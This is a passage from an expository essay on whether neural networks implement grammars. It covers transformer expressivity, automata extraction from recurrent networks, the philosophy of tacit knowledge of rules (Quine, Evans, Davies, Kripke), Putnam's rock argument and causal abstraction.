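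Liu and colleagues also showed that many automata have shortcuts whose number of layers does not grow with string length. For parity, the shortcut is roughly the counting method used in Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer. In the experiments, transformers often learned to output an automaton's state after every symbol almost perfectly with far fewer layers than there were symbols, so they cannot have computed each state from the one before. But their accuracy dropped on longer strings, and on parity it also dropped when the proportion of b's differed from that in training.

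No fixed-depth shortcut is known for some automata, including one that tracks the order of five cups as someone swaps them. Whether one exists depends on how two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, compare. Fixed-depth transformers can compute only problems in TC⁰, which are those solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The five-cup automaton is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class for circuits whose gates have only two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through swap sequences of every length.

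Most researchers expect TC⁰ to be smaller, but nobody has proved it, even though AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has forty groups of results on theoretical computer science, but this separation is not among them, and Göller and Manuel still treated it as hypothetical in November. Later that month Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no way to separate traditional complexity classes.

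### Grammars have no smallest form

A regular language has one smallest automaton, and a finite test can determine whether two automata are equivalent. Context-free grammars, which include all the grammars above, have rules that replace a single category with any sequence of categories and words. They have neither property. The two subtraction grammars, for example, are equally small, and neither is more basic than the other.

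In 1961 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they are weakly equivalent. In a common version of the argument, one takes any computer program and writes a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete and correct record of the program running until it halts. This is possible because a single mistake is enough to make a record incorrect, and a context-free grammar can describe each kind of mistake. If the program never halts, no such record exists, and the grammar generates all strings. A procedure for deciding equivalence could therefore determine whether the program halts by comparing this grammar with one that generates all strings. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

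Some pairs of grammars are still easy to compare, as the subtraction grammars are. But if two researchers write different-looking context-free grammars for the same network, no general method can determine whether the grammars describe the same set of strings, let alone whether they assign corresponding structures. If the researchers had written finite automata instead, they could reduce both to their smallest form and compare them.

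### From rules to networks

The one-number parity network described earlier used a trick suited to parity, but a more general method is to give each grammar rule its own unit. The parity grammar needs four such units, named after the rules E → aE, E → bO, O → aO and O → bE, along with an input unit for each letter and a start unit that is on only before the first letter. All weights are 1, and a rule's unit fires when its inputs add up to 2. The unit for E → bO gets input from the letter b and from every unit that leaves the derivation at E, namely the start unit and the units for E → aE and O → bE. The units for the other rules are connected in the same way.

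On *abb*, the units for E → aE, E → bO and O → bE fire in the same order as the steps that generate the string. A final output unit does the job of the fifth rule by turning on if the derivation is at E. It is hard to deny that this network implements the grammar.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors*, use the same kind of unit, which needs the right input together with any one of several predecessors. They proved that networks without negative weights are monotone, meaning that switching on more inputs never switches an output off. Whether a network needs negative weights to implement a given set of rules can therefore depend on how the letters are encoded. The parity network above needs none, but only because *a* has its own input unit. If *a* were encoded as the absence of input, changing an *a* to a *b*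 would switch on an input and sometimes have to switch the output off, which would require a negative weight.

Converting a finite automaton into a network is easy when the units are either on or off. With smooth units, small errors can build up over a long string until two states become indistinguishable. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proved in 1996 that large enough weights prevent this by pushing each unit back towards 0 or 1 at every step, so a smooth network can run any finite automaton on strings of any length.

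If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise all regular languages, and so cannot recognise all context-free languages, since every regular language is context-free. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by letting the network grow with its input. For longer strings, the network repeats a block of layers more times (looping) and has more blank symbols after the string to use as scratch space (padding).

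Blanks can hold the answers to questions such as "can the category A produce letters 3 to 7?" Working up from single letters to longer phrases could take as many rounds as the string has letters. The construction is faster because one can always cut a tree into pieces that each contain no more than about half of it. One of the pieces may be a phrase with a gap, such as an S with an E missing from its middle. Repeatedly halving the pieces takes a number of rounds proportional to log N, where N is the string's length.

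The construction needs a lot of scratch space, on the order of N⁶ blanks, because a phrase with a gap has four endpoints, which gives about N⁴ phrases, and each can be divided in about N² ways. For a string of 20 letters, that is 64 million blanks, ignoring constant factors. If the grammar never gives a string two structures, N³ blanks (8,000 for the same string) are enough, although the number of loops then grows with the square of the logarithm of N. If the grammar also has no rule with more than one category on its right side, N² blanks and a logarithmic number of loops are enough.

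Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers on several context-free languages, with padding no longer than the string itself. On palindromes, the best of five runs reached 68 per cent for an ordinary transformer and 72 per cent with looping and padding. The largest gain was on logical formulas written with the operator last, from 67 to 75 per cent. For a's followed by equally many b's, looping alone raised the score from 90 to 94 per cent. The extra resources helped a little, but no trained model reached the 100 per cent that an exact recogniser would score on any of these languages.

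Two other constructions from 2026 build in grammatical structure more directly. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider grammars without recursion, in which every structure has the same fixed depth. Their transformer predicts which words can come next. Its depth grows in proportion to the grammar's, and the categories at each level of the structure occupy their own region of the network's internal vectors. Such a grammar generates only finitely many sentences, so a large enough network could memorise them, but it would need exponentially more units. A network's size is therefore evidence about how it works, since one too small to have memorised the sentences must be using some regularity in them.

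Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, rewrote a classic parsing algorithm, CYK, as matrix multiplication. CYK fills in a table of which categories cover which stretches of the string. Number the gaps between the letters of *aab* from 0 to 3, and suppose that the table already has a D covering the second *a* (1 to 2) and an E covering the *b* (2 to 3). Each symbol and each number becomes a matrix with an approximate inverse, so the two entries are the products 1·D·2 and 2·E·3. The rule S → DE becomes a product that contains the inverses of D and E with S between them, and the inverse of 2 on either side:

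(1·D·2) · (2⁻¹·D⁻¹·S·E⁻¹·2⁻¹) · (2·E·3) ≈ 1·S·3

Everything next to its own inverse cancels, leaving the new table entry, an S from 1 to 3. One multiplication applies all the rules to all the entries at once. It also produces noise, partly because the inverses are only approximate. The noise causes errors in the plain version, so Zanzotto and colleagues add a step that cleans up the symbols after every round. The network approximates a symbolic algorithm, much as Smolensky imagined, and here the designers know exactly which algorithm it is.

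Training is not guaranteed to find any of these networks, as with the earlier constructions for parity. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the performance of actual transformers, and the theories were much more reliable at predicting that a task was hard than that it was easy. Predictions that a task is easy often rest on a hand-designed network. Parity is in TC⁰, for example, but the small transformers in their experiments failed to fit even the training strings.

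### From networks to rules

Researchers have also extracted automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. In a second paper from 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals, which split the space of possible vectors into cells. They started from the network's initial vector, fed the network each letter in turn, recorded which cell the new vector fell into, and continued until they reached no new cells. Each visited cell became a state, and a standard algorithm then merged the redundant states.

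The extracted automaton depended on the number of intervals. Omlin and Giles could extract several different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training strings, and they used a rule of thumb to choose one. The extracted automaton often classified long strings better than the network did. This is useful for someone who wants a reliable parity checker, but it means that the automaton misdescribes the network's behavior on the strings that only the automaton classifies correctly.

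In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata without choosing a fixed grid in advance. They used an algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about whether particular strings are in the language, and took the network's classifications as the answers. They then compared the automaton with a coarse division of the network's vectors. Where the two disagreed, they checked the network's classifications to find which was wrong, and divided the vectors more finely only if the division was wrong. The method also found short strings that networks with perfect test scores misclassified.

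John Kolen objected to extracting finite machines from recurrent networks in *Fool's Gold* (1994). A recurrent network's state moves through a continuous space, and the observer decides how to divide that space. Almost any division will produce a finite machine, even if the network does nothing that resembles moving between finitely many states.

A machine extracted from a system by treating nearby states as one can merge states that later produce different outputs. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop any whole part. Suppose the extracted machine treats 0.20 and 0.21 as the same state because they are so close. In the system, 0.20 goes through 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, while 0.21 goes through 0.42, 0.84, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.72. If the output depends on whether the number is above one half, the two agree for four steps and disagree at the fifth.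 Grouping only closer numbers together would delay this disagreement but not prevent it.

This objection is weaker against some divisions than others. If all the vectors in each region give the same answer, and each letter takes all of them into a single region, then the extracted automaton agrees with the network on every string. In the doubling example, the cell that contains 0.20 and 0.21 violates this condition, as any such cell eventually must. Checking the condition for a whole region is much harder than checking it for the vectors that some test strings reach, so an extraction from test strings remains open to Kolen's objection until someone checks the whole regions.

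Even a division that meets the condition may reveal little about how a network works. If a recurrent network recognises parity exactly, we can always divide the vectors it reaches into two regions by which continuations it accepts from them, and the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that the result is the parity machine. This holds even if the Even and Odd vectors are interspersed. Extraction is more informative if the regions are based on something other than the network's answers, such as the distances between vectors. The merging of vectors in van Rossem and Saxe's network is evidence of this kind, because exact answers don't require vectors to merge.

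### Translating there and back

If we can convert a network into rules and the rules back into a network without changing the set of strings they define, the network and the rules are weakly equivalent. These conversions can't establish a stronger equivalence, because they only have to preserve the set of strings.

A version of the earlier counter has a display that sticks at 999. Someone tests it on strings of up to 500 letters, extracts the two-state machine, writes out the five rules and builds a network with one unit per rule. The new network agrees with the original device on every string tested. But it never stores a total, and it correctly accepts a string of 1,000 b's, which the original rejects.

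## Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Long before anyone trained a transformer, philosophers asked what makes one of several grammars a person's real grammar. Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin, the other streamlined and written by the linguist Otto Jespersen. If the two grammars are weakly equivalent, the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars then fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from a few remnants of schoolwork.

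For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior truly, as the law of falling bodies fits falling bodies. A rule guides behavior if it helps cause it, and he held that a rule can guide only someone who knows it and can state it. Noam Chomsky's linguistics needed something in between, because Chomsky credited native speakers with tacit knowledge of one particular grammar that they cannot state. The sentences speakers accept can't show which of two equivalent grammars they know. If one divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, speakers will accept ABC either way. Asking them which division is real doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what the question means. Quine allowed that speakers' dispositions to accept some transformations or inferences and not others might distinguish the grammars, and he wanted linguists to say which dispositions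 count.

Chomsky replied that this is the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Physicists' data also fit more than one theory, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about which theory is true. Linguists, like physicists, can prefer simpler theories and look for evidence elsewhere. Any child can learn any human language, so facts about Japanese can count against a grammar of English if a learner equipped for Japanese would never arrive at that grammar. Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, compares the linguist's noun phrases to the physicist's quarks. Both are posits of the best available explanation, although linguists don't yet know what noun phrases correspond to in the brain.

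Experiments have since found some of the dispositions that Quine asked for. Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, describes a 1990 experiment by Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell. Participants read aloud sentences such as "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store" and then described pictures of someone giving something to someone. After reading the IBM sentence, they were more likely to choose the pattern of "gave a toy to Oliver" over that of "gave Oliver a toy". The IBM sentence and "gave a toy to Oliver" share a structure but hardly any words, and *to* introduces a place in the first and a recipient in the second. Grammars that generate the same strings but divide them differently can predict different effects of this kind.

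Chomsky's reply leaves half of the challenge unanswered. Evidence can favour one grammar over another only if having one differs from having the other, and nobody had yet said what that difference was.

### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans offered an account of the difference in 1981, using a language of a hundred sentences. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out the example and criticises it. Each sentence in the language is one of ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on) followed by one of ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on). If *a* denotes John and *F* is true of bald things, then *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

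One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has twenty-one: ten for what the names denote, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one under which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a fluent speaker's understanding of the hundred sentences fits both.

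Now suppose that a learner has met only the sentences that contain *F* or *a*. There are nineteen of them, ten with *F* and ten with *a*, with *Fa* in both groups. Every word of the language has appeared, and comparing *Fa* with *Fb* shows what the names contribute. A fluent speaker might also lose part of the language through injury or forgetting. Speakers who work in the two ways should differ in both situations:

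| | Stores whole sentences | Stores words and combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Has met only the nineteen sentences | Understands 19 | Understands all 100 |
| Loses one stored item | Loses 1 sentence | Loses the 10 sentences with that word |

Neither test is conclusive by itself. Someone could learn the language word by word and later memorise all hundred sentences as wholes. That person would have learned like the second speaker but would lose sentences like the first. Someone who stores whole sentences might keep the ten about John in the same part of the brain and lose them all to one small injury. Evans thought neurophysiology would settle the question. Wright thought Evans had the order reversed, since we would use evidence about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological theory to accept.

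The two speakers have the same dispositions to understand sentences, so Evans took tacit knowledge to be the underlying states that produce this understanding. To know tacitly that *a* denotes John is to be in a single state that, together with tacit knowledge of any predicate, leads the speaker to judge that the resulting sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. The word-by-word speaker has twenty such states. Two of them explain her reaction to any one sentence, and each helps explain her reactions to ten sentences.

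Evans did not think such states are beliefs. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from the children, or take a little every day to build up resistance. A rat that once got sick from the substance just avoids it. The state behind *a* is like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing *a*. On this account, a network could have tacit knowledge of a grammar without having any beliefs.

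Wright noticed that Evans counts twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms, with no state for the rule of combination. If the state for *a* already leads a speaker to the right judgement about every sentence containing *a*, given the predicate, then the rule needs no state of its own. In this language, a speaker who lost the rule would also look just like one who had lost the whole language. If the language had a second construction, such as questions formed by putting the name first, someone might lose all the questions and keep all the statements, which would be evidence of a separate state for the question construction.

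Wright also asked why a theory of causes should mention meaning at all. One could keep the hundred axioms and add that a single neural state helps explain the speaker's competence with all ten sentences containing *a*. But anyone who adds this accepts most of what Evans wanted. They leave out only what the state contributes to those sentences, and the axiom that *a* denotes John states that contribution.

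### Matching causes to derivations

Martin Davies generalised Evans's idea into a requirement that the causal structure of the speaker mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. The derivations for *Fa*, *Ga* and *Ha* all use the axiom about *a*, so if a speaker tacitly knows the theory, one component must help produce her understanding of all three, which Davies called a causal common factor. This factor must also be specific to those sentences. Someone who has memorised a hundred sentences may use a single process to search her memory for all of them, but that process doesn't correspond to the axiom about *a*, because it is common to the whole language.

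This still leaves open how the speaker does it. She might identify the name first and then the predicate, or the reverse, or both at once. In 1986 Christopher Peacocke proposed a level of description that ignores such differences. He called it level 1.5 because it falls between Marr's first level, the function that a system computes, and his second, the algorithm. A description at level 1.5 states the information that the algorithm uses. All three procedures use the facts that *a* denotes John and that *F* is true of bald things, while the memoriser uses a separate fact about each sentence. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* similarly describes theories of linguistic competence as picking out a class of algorithms that share some properties.

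The two parity devices from earlier differ at this level. The flipper relies on each b reversing the answer, whereas the counter relies on each b adding one to the total and on a separate fact about which totals are even.

Peacocke's level suits grammars well, since a grammar doesn't specify the order in which its rules apply. It also loosens Davies's requirement a little. Wright, whose own proposal compares speakers with homing pigeons, pointed out that a pigeon could embody all the information in a navigation program without having exactly one neural state for each line of the program. But some causal test is still needed, because without one, "drawing on" information would mean only behaving as if one had it.

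### Rules written down and rules built in

A push-button lamp that starts off and changes at every press keeps track of whether the number of presses is odd. It does this because of the shape of its switch, and it contains no statement of any rule. A computer could control the same lamp by looking up each change in a stored copy of the parity machine's table. If someone edits the table so that a press in state Odd leads back to Odd, the lamp will stay on after the first press, however many presses follow. To get the same behaviour from the ordinary lamp, someone would have to rebuild the switch.

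Talk of a "mental grammar" often suggests that people use grammars the way computers use programs, and several philosophers have doubted that they do. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, accepted that a computer could store a grammar and use it to process language. He examined the main evidence that people do the same, which came from comprehension and other linguistic abilities, the formal properties of grammatical rules, and how children acquire language. He found that none of it supported the view that a grammar governs speakers as a program governs a machine, because a system can do everything the evidence requires without containing an explicit statement of the rules.

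Berwick and Weinberg, replying to Stabler, pointed out that a grammar can relate to a parser (the system that works out a sentence's structure) in several ways. The parser might use the grammar's own rules. It might use different rules but build structures from which one can recover the grammar's structures, a relation called covering. Or the two might share only their inputs and outputs. They thought a grammar could be useful to psychologists even if its rules don't directly match the parser's, because it limits which parsers are possible.

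Michael Devitt's doubts go further. Devitt's target, in the formulation Pereplyotchik quotes, is the view that speakers have an unconscious attitude, such as belief, towards the rules of their language, and that a language faculty in the mind represents those rules. *Linguistics is not Psychology* adds that, on this view, speakers' intuitions about sentences are "the voice of competence", derived from the rules inside them. If that were so, asking the natives would be a good method after all. Devitt thinks a true grammar establishes only that something in speakers respects its rules. A grammar describes the structure of sentences, as the rules of chess describe legal moves, and a chess player's brain need not go through the rulebook. According to *Psychosyntax*, Devitt finds no evidence that speakers even embody the rules, and considers the possibility that they understand sentences by association,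 without representing syntax at all.

The priming experiment counts against that last possibility, because the sentences that influenced each other had little in common except their structure. Pereplyotchik also cites recordings of brain activity. Readers' brains responded to the misplaced *of* in "Don's of sketch the landscape" after about 125 milliseconds, but to the odd word *headache* in "Don's headache of the landscape" only after about 400. He infers that speakers build representations of syntactic structure. He then argues that they must also represent the rules, since every plausible model of how people parse sentences draws on rules. The second inference is weaker, because a parser could build a structure for every sentence without representing its rules, which could be built in like the lamp's.

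Part of this dispute is about the word "representation". Adger explains that when linguists say that a child constructs "a mental representation of the grammar", they usually mean a mental structure that *is* the grammar, described at a suitable level of abstraction from the neurons, and not a description of the grammar that something else in the brain consults. On this reading, Stabler's criticism doesn't refute Chomsky's claim, because the claim never required a stored text. The claim then needs an account of what makes a brain state one grammar and not another, and Davies's requirement is one.

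The parity network with one unit per rule shows why the distinction matters for networks. Each unit fires when its rule applies, but the network contains no statement of the rules that any mechanism could read. If having a grammar required storing a statement of it, this network would not have one, which seems wrong.

### Which infinite rule?

Quine's rival grammars classify every sentence the same way, but in 1982 Saul Kripke raised a problem about rules that give different results in some cases. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes it true that she was adding. Her dispositions don't seem to settle this, because they are finite (some numbers are too long for anyone to take in) and include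 dispositions to make mistakes.

Looking inside a device answers part of this. The flipper has nothing in it that keeps track of length, so it can't have a hidden cut-off at 10,000 letters. But looking inside the counter whose display sticks at 999 doesn't tell us whether it is following the parity rule with a defect or perfectly following a rule with a limit. Kripke observed that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so the standard has to come from whoever chose the task and the training data. We need that standard only to call some of the network's outputs errors, not to explain what the network does.

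### Do transformers know rules?

In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) found that researchers went from saying a rule fits a model's behaviour to saying the rule guides it, without noticing the shift. Researchers typically argued that because a rule describes a task and a model succeeds at that task, the model has internalised the rule. The argument also needs the premise that the model would fail without the rule, and nobody knew how well a network could do without one.

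They tested T5, a transformer that Google trained on large amounts of text, by training it further on short strings of letters. It learned to copy or reverse a string, to tell copies from reversals, to detect palindromes, and to detect whether any letter occurs twice. One test used ten letters for training and ten others for testing. In another, the letters in a training string predicted the answer. For example, training strings with a repeated letter might all use the first ten letters, and those without one the other ten. The test strings then swapped the two sets. The table gives the percentage correct for the worse and the better of the two kinds of item in each task. In the last column, about one training example in ten broke the link between letters and answers.

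| Task | New letters | Letters swapped | Swapped, with exceptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | 97–100 | 72–75 | 99–100 |
| Tell copies from reversals | 88–100 | 0 | 100 |
| Detect palindromes | 90–100 | 0–7 | 90–91 |
| Detect a repeated letter | 96–100 | 8–10 | 10–30 |

The middle column is a small experimental version of Kripke's problem. During training, "answer by the letters" and "answer by the pattern" fit the data equally well, and the swapped test shows which one T5 learned. A network that guessed would score about 50, so scores near zero mean that T5 was following the letters. When the training data include exceptions, only the pattern fits all of the data, but answering by the letters is still right nine times out of ten, and T5 seems to have kept doing that on repeated letters.

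Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues warn that the high scores on new letters might come from similarities between the vectors that stand for the letters, rather than from real rules. Suppose one letter is (0, 1) and another is (1, 0). A network that compares vectors number by number will compare 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 when it checks either letter against itself, so practice with one letter carries over to the other. Such a network may still have a rule, though. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call a rule abstract if it mentions no particular inputs, and a procedure that compares any two vectors number by number mentions none. It is more useful to ask how far the procedure extends. If it fails for values that never appeared in training, it has the limits that Marcus described with his training space.

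They explain the results in terms of memory. When T5 copies a string, it can attend to one position at a time and write whatever letter is there into the output. The input and output then act as an external memory, and T5 as the processor that reads and writes it. When T5 classifies a string, it has to do all the work internally before giving a single answer. This would explain why copying and reversing survived the swap so much better than the other tasks. A simpler explanation is that, in the copying task, the word "copy" or "reverse" came before each string, so T5 had a reliable cue besides the letters and didn't have to discover any pattern to choose between the two. The idea of external memory may still be right, and it has become more relevant since 2022, because language models now often write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

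The emphasis on memory comes from *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2010), by the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King. As Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues present it, symbolic computation needs a memory and a separate processor that reads from and writes to it. On this argument, neural networks cannot have this division because what one part of a network contributes depends on many other parts, and a change to any part affects all the others. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that a system can represent an abstract rule only if it holds the rule in one component and information about the particular input in another.

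This demand is too strong a test for having a rule if it means that a processor must read a stored rule. The push-button lamp would fail it, and so would the parity network with one unit per rule. Passing the test also isn't enough, as Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge, because a computer can use its memory to store a hundred separate sentences instead of a rule. The demand makes more sense if it means only that whatever functions as the rule should stay the same while the inputs vary. All trained networks partly meet this condition automatically, since their weights stay fixed while their activations change. It is still uncertain whether the weights that function as a rule can be separated from those that store facts about particular words. The premise that every change has global effects can't settle this in advance, because it is too strong. In the translation network that Boleda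 cites, changing one unit altered the gender of a phrase and left the rest of the phrase intact.

Davies himself thought that networks of the kind Smolensky described could not have tacit knowledge. He required inputs of the same kind to share a physical property that engages the common factor, but in these networks the vector for *coffee* differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that it is enough for the vectors to be close together and for the network to process them through the same mechanism.

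Her main evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights in one layer of a language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This is Evans's test of loss carried out deliberately. Edits like this one usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had stored every sentence about the tower separately, the edit should have changed only the sentence it targeted. Budding treats the result as preliminary because the edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed other facts, and because the study tested facts about the world, not grammar. A later study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

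## Implementation as a causal correspondence

Davies required a speaker's causal structure to mirror the derivations in a grammar. A requirement like this is useful only if some systems fail it. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. If the proof is sound, no ordinary object would fail such a requirement.

### The rock and the wall

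Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and replies to it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, as the parity machine does when it reads only b's. Signals from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. If we count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as the rock's A-state, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as its B-state, then over the seven minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. The same construction works for any ordinary object and any automaton that runs without input.

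In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. If such arguments work, a trained network and the table under the computer both implement the grammar the network learned.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas an automaton's table also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that the mapping leaves out. And if the table has states that this run never visits, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers therefore requires every transition in the table to hold reliably, whether or not it ever occurs. He doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅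 or s₇" is not a natural state, because he doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish natural from unnatural states.

This requirement excludes less than one would hope, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without input. The clock steps reliably through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. If we match the clock's successive states to the automaton's, and use other dial settings for runs that start from other states, all the required transitions hold. Chalmers concludes that automata without input have too little structure to describe anything interesting.

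Automata that read input are harder to match because the same state can lead to different successors depending on the letter read. But a device can still be matched to one if it gives the right outputs and keeps a list of every letter it has read. Each list is a different physical state, so we can map it to the state the automaton would be in after those letters. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero for every number. Once it has a dial and a list of its inputs, it also implements a machine that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

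A transformer's vectors near the input amount to a list of the input symbols. If we assign each list to a state of the parity machine by whether it contains an even number of b's, any transformer that solves parity implements that machine. That includes Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer, which computes no running state.

Chalmers traces the trouble to finite automata having states without parts. He proposes combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the transitions must hold for every combination of component values. A system whose regions each store only their own history doesn't meet this definition, because the next value of one component usually depends on the others. A system would meet it if every region stored the contents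 of all the regions, but with three components it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large as at the start. Chalmers accepts that his definition wrongly counts this impossibly large system as an implementation, and he leaves the missing condition for others to find.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, argues that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers had already allowed that Putnam's construction captures a trace. But a trace is not enough to support a claim about grammar, because the parity machine's run on *abb* is also a run of countless other machines that treat other strings differently.

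Searle thought that a tighter definition of implementation, which mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar. He cared more about a further claim, that physical states have no computational role until someone assigns them one. Chalmers accepts a mild version of this. He says that most systems implement several automata and an observer can choose which one to talk about, but whether a system implements a given automaton is a matter of fact. For trained networks this answer seems good enough, since people have already chosen the grammar and decided what the inputs and outputs stand for, though they still have to choose how to map the states in between.

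### Causal abstraction

Requiring separate regions is a problem for neural networks, which can spread all the elements of a sentence over the same units, as in Smolensky's tensor product representations. Chalmers himself suspected that the requirement was too strict, because a computer may move a variable's value around in its memory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) keeps the idea of matching causal structure but allows more ways of dividing a system into parts.

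They start from causal models, which consist of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from those of other variables. Their running example is a circuit for a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The participant sees two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers thought it required symbols.

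The circuit has four input variables, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

An intervention changes a mechanism, most simply by fixing a variable at some value. If we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C is 1 exactly when the first pair matches.

Now let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as the circuit. We need one map, τ, from states of L to states of H, and another, ω, from interventions on L to interventions on H. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

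τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit with it. The two results must be equal. This satisfies Chalmers's counterfactual requirement, because the equation also covers interventions that nobody carries out.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that leaves out detail. It assigns each variable in H its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups. We translate the values of each group into values of the matching variable and ignore any variables in L that are left over.

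The flipper is a constructive abstraction of the counter, because we can sort the counter's totals into even and odd. If someone sets the total to 7, the counter carries on as the flipper does from Odd. If the counter's display sticks at 999, the equation fails at that point, because one more b leaves the total odd when the flipper would move to Even. Englberger and Dhami (2025) note in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* that an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction. So if the counter is an abstraction of some network, the flipper is too.

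### A small network, step by step

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a neural network for the pairs task. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are again 0 or 1, and its first layer has four units:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. Let p be the sum of these two units and q the sum of the other two, so that each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatch. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two values, subtracts 0.99p and 0.99q, and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

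| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

The last two output weights must be −0.99. With +0.99, the bottom row would give 1.98, and the answer would be wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts these terms in its formula for a larger version of this network.

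To get from the network to the circuit, we group the first two units as B₁ and the next two as B₂, and ignore the second layer. We translate each group as 1 if its two units are equal and 0 if they are not. This throws away some information, because the first two units are 1 and 0 when x₁ is larger, and 0 and 1 when x₂ is larger. The later layers use only the sum, so they don't need this information.

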